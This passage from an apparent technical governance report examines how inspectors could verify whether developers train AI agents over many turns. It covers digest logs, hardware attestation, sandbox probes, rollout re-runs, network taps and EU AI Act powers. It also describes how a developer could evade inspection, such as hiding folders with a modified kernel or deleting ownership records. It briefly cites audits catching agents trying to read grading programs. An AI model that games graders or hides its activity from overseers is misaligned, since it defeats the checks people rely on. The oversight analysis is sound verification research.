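Reinforcement learning is also where the method is weakest. Shavit wants developers to store a hash of their training data before a run, so that they can't invent a matching transcript afterwards. But in reinforcement learning the model produces much of the data as it learns, and he sees no obvious way to extend the idea to cover this. Even for ordinary training, no known method provably rules out forged transcripts.

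Larger runs are also easier to catch. Shavit calculates how many chips an inspector would have to examine each year to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run. For a developer with 100,000 chips, the number is 24,300 if the run is the size of GPT-3's, but only 771 if it is about thirty times that size. By his figures, GPT-3 would take 3,640 days on one H100, a common AI chip. Most of Amazon's runs used 16 chips, so even one that lasted the full two weeks would have taken only 224 chip-days. Reflection's main campaign used 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or about 294,000 chip-days. The chips may differ, but an inspector would have a good chance of noticing Reflection's campaign and could easily miss one of Amazon's runs.

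Scher and Thiergart rely more on physical access, which they think can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras. The developer would keep a register of what each chip did, and the inspectors would verify parts of it, for instance by re-running some of the work in a data centre both sides trust. If the register is correct and too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run, the developer has complied. This works better for a limit on the size of training runs than for the tool-only rule, because a developer could truthfully record every hour as "reinforcement learning" and the inspectors wouldn't know whether the model had acted over many turns.

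*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines six layers of evidence: security features in AI chips, taps on the network between them, sensors for measurements such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance without the others. The proposal covers activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so Reflection's campaign would be a borderline case.

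They also discuss code review, but by "code" they mainly mean the training algorithm. One of their checks is whether a program has the structure of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. Multi-turn and single-answer training both have that structure and differ in the loop that produces the data, so this check would not distinguish them. Baker and colleagues also suggest that an AI model could read the code and look for malicious features, and it would make sense to give it the developer's driving script.

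The staff layers may be the most practical check on a false driving script. Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send employees to a building the inspector controls, where the employees could compare the developer's declarations with what they know. An engineer who worked on the sandboxes could tell within minutes whether a loop was missing from the script. This needs no new hardware, and a developer who cheated would have to keep many people quiet. OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 712 to Gemini. But the group that knows the driving script may be much smaller, and a developer who planned to cheat would choose its members carefully.

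### Four ways to tie a file to a run

A log of digests is the cheapest way to connect files to a run. Whenever a sandbox starts, the developer's software adds an entry $e_n$ with the digests of the files it used, and hashes the entry together with the previous hash:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n)$$

Once a day, the developer sends the latest $h_n$ to the inspector. If the developer later changes an old entry, every hash after it changes, and the log no longer matches the inspector's copies. The digests don't disclose what is in a private image. Each takes 32 bytes, so storing one for each of the 3.13 million sandboxes in Amazon's two weeks would take about 100 MB.

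One digest per sandbox would often be too few, because DeepSeek adds toolkits when a sandbox starts and LEGO-RL attaches its harness from separate storage. The log needs a digest for every added layer and attached volume, and it should also include the pod's settings and the driving script. A developer who wanted to substitute a false script would then have to prepare it before the run rather than just before the inspection.

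The log can't show that an entry was true when the developer's software wrote it. It also can't show that every sandbox has an entry, because a developer could run two systems and log only one.

Logging in advance would also recover part of what Shavit's method loses in reinforcement learning. Nobody can hash a rollout before the model produces it, but the developer usually knows the tasks and images beforehand. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), a paper on training a coding system, describes a check of all 14,601 training environments before the run. A fixed list separates the training tasks from the evaluation tasks, and the team kept the run's settings with its logs. If a developer sent the hash of such a list to an inspector before training, it couldn't later move a task between the two groups. The inspector would then have good evidence of whether the developer meant a task for training,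 which the image's name could not provide.

With hardware attestation, the inspector relies less on the developer's word. As a machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one, and a chip signs the hashes with a private key that the developer can't read. The inspector compares the signed hashes with those of approved software. If the approved software also hashes every image and attached layer before starting a container, the signed record covers the sandbox as well.

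The signature covers only what the machine measured, so it wouldn't show how many commands a sandbox later received. To count them, the approved software would have to log them too, and the developer would have to allow that logging on its machines.

The hardware is also less secure than the idea requires. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. A developer has unlimited time alone with its machines, so they would add physical inspections of a random sample.

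A live probe is a program that the inspector runs inside working sandboxes, much as Amazon's probe compares a pod's actual conditions with its declared ones. It could hash the files, list the running programs and try to reach outside addresses. It would detect unenforced network rules and any layers that the developer added at startup but that are missing from the stored image. If it ran during a task, it might also find a half-finished script or an open terminal session.

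But the probe can only read the sandbox's contents through its kernel, which the developer controls. A modified version of gVisor, for example, could hide a folder from any program the inspector runs. Attesting the kernel would make this harder. Many sandboxes also last only minutes, so the probe must run during training, and a developer might object that it disturbs the rollouts. On a platform like Moonshot's, the inspector could instead fork a sandbox and examine the copy.

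The inspector can also test a declared image by re-running a rollout. The inspector starts a sandbox from the image, sends it the recorded commands in order and compares the results with the recorded ones. This doesn't require the model or any AI chips, and it is much quicker than the original rollout because the sandbox doesn't have to wait for the model between commands. If the developer has deleted a tool that the model used, the inspector will see the command fail in the re-run.

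Honest re-runs don't always match the original run, because dates, process numbers and websites change, and some tests pass or fail by chance. Developers face the same problem when they prepare tasks. *CodeMidas* (2026), which describes a method for making coding tasks, reports that its team checks every task in six fresh containers under training settings. The tests must fail in both containers with the unrepaired code and pass in all four with the known solution. Tasks that pass this check should give a reliable verdict in a re-run, though the exact output text may still vary.

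A dishonest developer could choose which rollouts to submit. For example, a developer who claimed to do single-answer training could submit a thousand genuine rollouts with one script each, and all of them would re-run correctly. The inspector therefore needs to pick the rollouts from a record that the developer can't easily edit, and Shavit's transcript could provide one. The inspector would choose a weight update at random and look up the rollouts used to compute it. Each rollout would run again from its declared files, and a trusted cluster would repeat the update.

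If the developer had substituted an image, rerunning the recorded commands would probably give different results. If it had invented the rollouts, repeating the update would probably not produce the recorded weights. The inspector could also test whether the model would have written those commands. According to Baker and colleagues, a model's output can be reproduced exactly if both sides use the same random seeds, process the same inputs together and use whole-number arithmetic.

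This combination would connect a sandbox file to a change in a model, which no file could do by itself. But it depends on chips that record their weights and a method that reliably detects forged transcripts, two parts of Shavit's system that don't exist yet. A developer could adopt the digest log and the re-runs now, since both need only ordinary software.

### Sandboxes on ordinary processors

Sandboxes mostly need ordinary processors (CPUs), but the verification proposals concentrate on AI chips. Shavit would monitor only specialised AI chips. Scher and Thiergart would exclude data centres that lack them, partly to keep inspections manageable. Baker and colleagues include the CPUs in an AI cluster in their chip-security layer, but they suggest, as one option, moving non-AI work to CPUs elsewhere. A developer could describe running a test suite as non-AI work.

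An inspector who followed any of these proposals could therefore account for every GPU and never see a sandbox. The machines that run the sandboxes may not belong to the developer. DeepSeek, for example, rents cloud machines at busy times. Extending the chip registers to CPUs would be impractical, because every company with a website uses CPUs.

It would be easier to watch the connection between the two sides. The model runs on AI chips, so its commands have to leave the GPU cluster and the results have to come back. Even encrypted traffic has sizes, times and directions:

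| What is happening | Traffic seen from the GPU cluster |
|---|---|
| Single-answer training | One finished answer goes out and one result returns |
| Multi-turn training, harness beside the model | A short command goes out, output returns, and another command follows after a pause |
| Multi-turn training, harness in the sandbox | A request for the next action arrives, an action goes out, and another request follows |
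| A customer using a coding assistant | Much the same as with a harness in the sandbox |

The pattern is easiest to recognise when the harness runs beside the model, as DeepSeek's did before V4.1. If the harness runs in the sandbox instead, the GPU cluster appears to be serving customers, and the inspector would have to ask who owns the addresses the requests come from. If thousands of these apparent customers were on machines that the developer itself rents, that would need an explanation, but the explanation could still be evaluation rather than training.

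Storing this traffic would be feasible. If every rollout used the full 300,000 tokens that Epoch AI allows in its tests, at about four bytes per token, Amazon's 1.24 million rollouts would come to roughly 1.5 TB. This assumes that each piece of text crosses the connection only once. The traffic between AI servers, which Baker and colleagues consider, is much harder to store because a single tap could fill a 1 TB disk in ten seconds.

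The small volume is a problem for one of the ideas Scher and Thiergart favour, which is to divide AI chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text could pass over the slow connections, but the data that chips exchange during a large training run could not. Tool calls are text, and a run on 16 chips fits inside one group, so Amazon could have trained its agents under such a limit without noticing it.

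A developer could avoid a tap on the outside connection by running sandboxes on the CPUs inside the GPU servers. It could also keep one encrypted connection open and mix thousands of rollouts in it, which would hide the pauses in each. A tap therefore works best when the developer must also hand over the decryption key, or at least a record of which messages belong to which rollout.

### Trade secrets, leaked tasks and volume

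Developers would have reasonable objections to these proposals. Shavit accepts that showing source code directly to an inspector may be unacceptable, and a driving script can contain training methods that took a company years to develop. If the tasks and answers in task images leaked, other companies could train on them, and tests based on them would lose their value. Images may also contain keys and internal addresses, and a complete set of network rules would help anyone trying to attack the sandboxes.

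Reading the files on the developer's premises deals with much of this. The inspector uses a computer without a network connection and takes away only notes and digests. Nuclear inspectors work under similar conditions, accompanied by the facility's representatives. The inspector could still remember a clever training method, so the two sides would have to agree in advance which files are relevant. Most of the driving script is probably irrelevant to the number of turns.

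Confidential computing, a hardware feature that keeps data hidden while a program works on it, would show the inspector even less. Both sides approve a program, the developer supplies encrypted files, and only the program's short answer comes out. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit group, for safety evaluations. The method would work well for narrow questions, such as whether an image matches its logged digest or how many commands each rollout contains. It is less suitable for reading a script in an open-ended way, because the inspector may not know what to ask until something looks odd. The answers would also be only as reliable as the hardware, and would share the weaknesses of attestation.

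The volume of rollouts is the weakest objection to inspecting them, because developers already examine their own in bulk. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes audits every one to three days, each covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions from 147 environments. The team searched the commands for signs of cheating, such as attempts to read the grading program or to find later versions of the code, and confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it. Software that searches commands this way can also count the turns in each session.

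An inspector would need far fewer sessions than that. If 1% of a developer's rollouts were multi-turn, a random sample of 300 would include at least one with a probability of about 95%:

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

The sample must come from a complete list, which the developer would have to supply. Even then, a sample of sandbox sessions would miss any training that uses no sandboxes, such as Kimi-Dev's final fine-tuning.

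### What the EU's AI Act would reach

The European Commission already has some power to demand such files. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act allows it to request a general-purpose model's technical documentation from the provider, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation must describe the training process, including methods and main design choices. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model and to request access to it through technical means "including source code".

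A driving script is source code and shows how a model was trained, so the Commission would have a good argument for requesting it. The argument for requesting container images and network rules is less certain, because the Act doesn't mention them and the Commission would have to explain why it needs them. It could probably do so if a provider's description of its training seemed false, or if the sandboxes mattered to a serious risk that the provider has to assess.

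The Act does not forbid training agents, so the Commission couldn't use these powers to enforce a tool-only rule. The two articles don't provide for a probe in a running sandbox or a tap on a data centre's network. The Commission would mostly receive what the provider chose to send. However, a provider that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A log of digests recorded during training would make it much easier to prove that the provider had substituted a file.

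## The cases compared, with a worked inspection

Until developers log the digests of their files or AI chips record model weights, an inspector has to combine several traces, each of which can have an innocent explanation. This table shows how the traces differ across the documented cases. The first five rows cover agent training, and the last two cover single-answer training.

| Case | Task image | Persistent session | Snapshots | Network access | Link to a trainer | Scale |
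|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Complete, one per task | Yes, while the pod lasts | None known | Blocked in two of four campaigns | Owner reference | 3.13 million sandboxes in two weeks |
| DeepSeek | Layers that join at creation | Yes, except for function calls | Disk, and memory for microVMs | Allowed services differ by task | Worker container since V4.1 | About 3 million sandboxes a day per unit |
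| Tencent | Public repair tasks | Yes, with `tmux` | Unknown | Some restrictions | Unknown | Millions of sandboxes a day |
| Reflection | One or several per task | Yes | Unknown | Filtered by a separate component | Placement policy | Over 100 million rollouts in four weeks |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | 1.5 million images | Yes, with pauses | Disk and memory, with forks | Unknown | Pauses that coincide with weight updates | 51 million sandboxes |
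| Moonshot, Kimi-Dev | Over 25,000 images on its platform | No | Unknown | Unknown | Rewards only | Over 10,000 sandboxes at once |
| Google's tutorial | One Django image | No | None | Open, apart from one address | Driving script | About 200 sandboxes |

Scale does not reliably indicate the kind of training. Yang and colleagues describe Kimi-Dev's platform as "use-and-destroy", yet it can run nearly as many sandboxes at once as Amazon did at its peak of 11,858. Amazon's total also leaves out much other work. Yan and colleagues report that about ten other users ran at least 299 jobs on Sandman between late July and mid-October, with up to 896 GPUs in a single job.

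Network access can even be misleading evidence. Amazon blocked its agents' outgoing traffic in two campaigns, whereas Google's policy lets single-answer sandboxes contact the whole internet except one address, from which code could steal cloud credentials. Even that block may have no effect, because the policy applies to pods with a particular label, and the tutorial's template uses the label's words only to choose which machine runs the pod. The policy covers the sandboxes only if other software adds the label.

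### Where the harness runs and when the environment comes together

The cases differ most in where the harness runs. Amazon runs it outside the sandboxes, in the training job's worker programs. DeepSeek ran it inside the GPU job until V4.1 and now runs it in a sandbox. LEGO-RL attaches it to the task's sandbox. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, describes KwaiEnv, a training system that works with Claude Code, OpenCode and other harnesses without changes to their code. KwaiEnv relays the harness's model requests over the network, so an engineer only has to set an address and credentials.

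In KwaiEnv's design, that address may be the best evidence of training in the sandbox, since a programmer's own copy of Claude Code would normally contact a different one. A company that offers its own model to programmers would also change the address, so the inspector would still have to find out which program handles requests there.

An inspector who searched only the sandboxes could find LEGO-RL's harness but miss Amazon's, although both trained agents to repair software. The inspector would do better to start by asking the developer which machine runs the program that sends the tool calls.

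The cases also differ in when the environment is complete. Amazon and Google prepare whole images in advance, except for the command daemon that Amazon attaches. DeepSeek combines its layers when a sandbox starts, and Reflection attaches extra images for tasks with several containers. *Sandboxes for Reinforcement Learning* (Huynh, 2026) recommends building the environment once, saving a snapshot and restoring it for every rollout.

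A developer who followed Huynh's advice might truthfully answer a request for "all task images" with one general base image. The inspector should ask for every file that was in the sandbox just before the model ran its first command.

### What each trace can rule out

An inspector must distinguish multi-turn training from single-answer training, and training from evaluation and hosting. Most traces help with only one of these tasks.

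| Trace | Multi-turn or single-answer training? | Training, or evaluation and hosting? |
|---|---|---|
| Task image | Weak evidence, since both can use a repository | Very weak evidence |
| Persistent session | Strong evidence of many turns | Very weak evidence |
| Snapshot from mid-task | Strong evidence, if many commands came before it | Weak evidence, unless its timing matches weight updates |
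| Network access | Weak evidence, except for a path to a search service or a model server | Very weak evidence |
| Link to a trainer | No evidence | Strong evidence of training |
| Scale | Very weak evidence | Some evidence against evaluation, little against hosting |

### One invented inspection

Suppose an inspector examines one group of sandboxes at a fictional developer. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured how often these traces occur. The hypotheses concern only this group, since a company can train and evaluate models on the same service.

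| Illustrative probability | A: multi-turn training | B: single-answer training | C: evaluation or hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the inspection | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Repository images, if the hypothesis is true | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Long persistent sessions, if the hypothesis is true | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Ownership by a training job, if the hypothesis is true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Repository images get only 0.2 under B because single-answer training can also use maths problems or short programs, which need no repository. Ownership gets 0.05 under C because a few evaluations may run inside a training job.

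If the inspector finds all three traces, Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the three figures below it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
A&: 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.1296\\
B&: 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.0036\\
C&: 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.0080
\end{aligned}
$$

The products add up to 0.1412, and dividing each by this total gives the corresponding probability. For A, that is 0.1296 / 0.1412, or about 92%. The next table repeats the calculation with one record unavailable each time, leaving out that record's factor.

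| Evidence (illustrative) | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three traces | 0.1296 (92%) | 0.0036 (3%) | 0.0080 (6%) | 0.1412 |
| No ownership record | 0.144 (47%) | 0.004 (1%) | 0.160 (52%) | 0.308 |
| No session record | 0.144 (64%) | 0.072 (32%) | 0.010 (4%) | 0.226 |
| No record of the images | 0.162 (83%) | 0.018 (9%) | 0.016 (8%) | 0.196 |

The ownership link and the long sessions count against different alternatives to multi-turn training. The ownership link is 18 times more likely under multi-turn training than under evaluation or hosting, but equally likely under single-answer training. Long sessions are 18 times more likely under multi-turn training than under single-answer training, but only slightly more likely than under evaluation or hosting. Without the ownership record, evaluation or hosting is the leading explanation, and without the session record, single-answer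 training is still a serious possibility.

An inspector who already has convincing session records would therefore learn little from a thousand more, and would do better to find out which job owned the sandboxes.

The result also depends on the starting figures. If A began at 0.05, with the rest divided equally between B and C, the same three traces would raise it only to 70%. If the developer were known for scoring repository repairs, as Moonshot did with Kimi-Dev, 0.8 would be a fairer probability of finding repository images under B. With that change and the original starting probabilities, A would end at 85%.

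### Traces that depend on each other

Multiplying the figures is valid only if the traces are independent within each hypothesis. For example, evaluators with long sessions must be no more likely than other evaluators to have sandboxes that belong to a training job. This could easily be false. If a developer starts its agent evaluations through its training software, that one engineering decision can produce repository images, long sessions and sandboxes that belong to a training job.

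If the ownership link has a probability of 0.4 rather than 0.05 among evaluators and hosts that already show the other two traces, the product for C rises from 0.008 to 0.064, and the probability of A falls from 92% to 66%. The same three traces are then no longer close to conclusive.

Counting one trace twice causes the opposite error. Long lifetimes and low processor use both result from a sandbox waiting for a model. If the inspector treats them as separate evidence and applies the session figures twice, the probability of B falls from about 2.5% to 0.15%. The inspector would then be unlikely to believe a developer that really was doing single-answer training but had unusually slow test servers.

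A missing record also differs from a search that finds nothing. The 47% in the table applies to an inspector who never saw the ownership records. If the inspector reads complete manifests and finds no link, the likelihoods of that result are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.95, and the probability of A falls to 9%. A dishonest developer could therefore gain a great deal by deleting a few lines from the manifests.

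The inspector can allow for this by assuming that four in five developers who train agents would delete the link if they had one. The absence of a link then leaves A at 44%, so the inspector learns almost nothing from it. But the same assumption weakens the evidence from a link that the inspector does find, because few developers who train agents would have left it there. All three traces together then put A at only 69%.

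Developers can also plant traces. A developer could run thousands of real single-answer jobs from the same images, so that a random sample of sandboxes would contain mostly short sessions. It could also name an evaluation job as the owner of its training sandboxes. An employee with a grudge could add a trainer's name to sandboxes that weren't used for training. If a trace is easy to plant, its likelihood ratio should be close to 1 unless an independent record supports it.

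### Ordinary work that resembles agent training

Long sessions get 0.8 under C because many ordinary programs also wait for instructions. Automated software builds resemble agent training in other ways. When a programmer changes code, a build system starts a container, copies the repository at an exact commit, installs packages and runs the tests. A large company may do this thousands of times a day. But the commands come from a fixed list, so there are usually no long pauses while a model responds. Most of the commits are also recent, whereas a set of repair tasks would contain old commits from just before known fixes.

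Hosted notebooks do have the pauses, because a notebook is a web page where an analyst runs code one piece at a time, and it keeps its variables in memory while the analyst thinks. The port number can also match, because the popular notebook program Jupyter and the command server in Google's tutorial both use 8888 by default. But notebooks normally belong to individual users, and outside an online course it would be odd for a thousand people to open the same one in the same minute.

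Customers' coding agents are the hardest to distinguish from agents in training, because they also act over many turns. E2B rents out microVMs that start from snapshots. Customers can save a microVM's disk and memory, restrict its outside connections and make up to 100 copies of a saved state. E2B lists coding agents, data analysis, browser agents, reinforcement learning and evaluations as common uses. A copy of the settings would not show which of these uses a customer intended.

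The subscription might not distinguish training from ordinary software work either. E2B's Pro plan costs $150 a month plus usage and allows 100 sandboxes at once, each for up to 24 hours. Amazon's trainer usually used 32 rollouts per weight update, so both a small training run and a software team with a few dozen coding agents would fit within the limit.

Other services combine these uses. In *Fly’s new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes*, Willison (2026) describes persistent machines with saved checkpoints as a safe place for programmers to run coding agents. Fly, which sells the machines, sponsors some of Willison's work. In the talk *From fork() to Fleet* (2026), the OpenAI engineer Bhardwaj explains how to build cloud sandboxes for both agents and reinforcement learning, and argues that persistent disks and efficient snapshots make long-running agent work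 reliable.

IT Brief UK, citing Google Cloud, reports that people use Ray for data pipelines as well as training, so a sandbox running on Ray does not necessarily belong to someone who trains agents.

Engineers' own tests could cause the most convincing false alarms. To measure the speed of tool calls, Yan and colleagues started 1,024 sandboxes from a software-repair image on each of three systems, and each run sent an average of 30 commands per sandbox. The commands did nothing, and no model was involved. Huang and colleagues replaced the model with a recorded sequence of tool calls, so a command log from their test would look like an agent at work.

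Training can also be mistaken for ordinary use. While Amazon still trained on a commercial sandbox service, its rollouts had the same settings as ordinary customer sessions. Its pattern of requests was less typical. When Python and maths rollouts ended together, requests to stop sessions reached about 117 a second, including retries, against a default limit of 30.

False alarms become a bigger problem if inspectors search widely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 companies with sandboxes break the tool-only rule, and that a screening test flags 90% of those companies and 5% of the others. It would flag 18 offenders and 49 innocent companies. The test might be acceptable for choosing which companies to visit, but not as grounds for a fine.

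### Tests of classification accuracy

Replacing the invented figures with better ones would require testing how accurately people or programs classify sandboxes whose purpose the testers already know. A brief search found no such test based on container images, manifests or other configuration files. The closest studies use measurements from AI chips and data centres.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposed that cloud companies classify their customers' work using technical data about clusters and machines. It cited research that reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treated both reliable classification and resistance to deception as unsolved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still considered classification untested against operators who try to disguise their work.

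Two later studies began to fill that gap. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested a classifier for detecting whether a GPU is being used for training. Its dataset contained 93 training workloads, 40 that ran finished models and 19 that did not involve machine learning. Of the training workloads, 59 were disguised as one of the other two kinds. The study reports high accuracy for the classifier but does not address the number of turns.

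In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) recorded 930 five-second electrical traces from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier distinguished between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Detection was less reliable for some attempts to disguise training, though an additional rule recovered most of the loss.

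These methods could partly replace the ownership link, because they help distinguish training from evaluation. They can't replace session records, because single-answer and multi-turn training both update a model's weights. They also don't show which sandboxes a GPU was working with, so a developer could be training one model while evaluating another in the sandboxes. In most of Amazon's runs, half the chips generated actions, and a classifier that examined only those chips would probably miss the training.

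In a test based on configuration files, even the best classifier could not tell from Google's image alone whether it was used for single-answer or multi-turn training, because the image could serve either without any change. The classifier could only guess from how common each kind of training is. A useful test would give some participants only the images, and others the manifests, driving scripts and session records as well, to measure how much each addition improves accuracy. It would also need files from companies whose systems the participants had never seen. Otherwise, they could do well by learning how Amazon names its pods, without being able to recognise agent training elsewhere.
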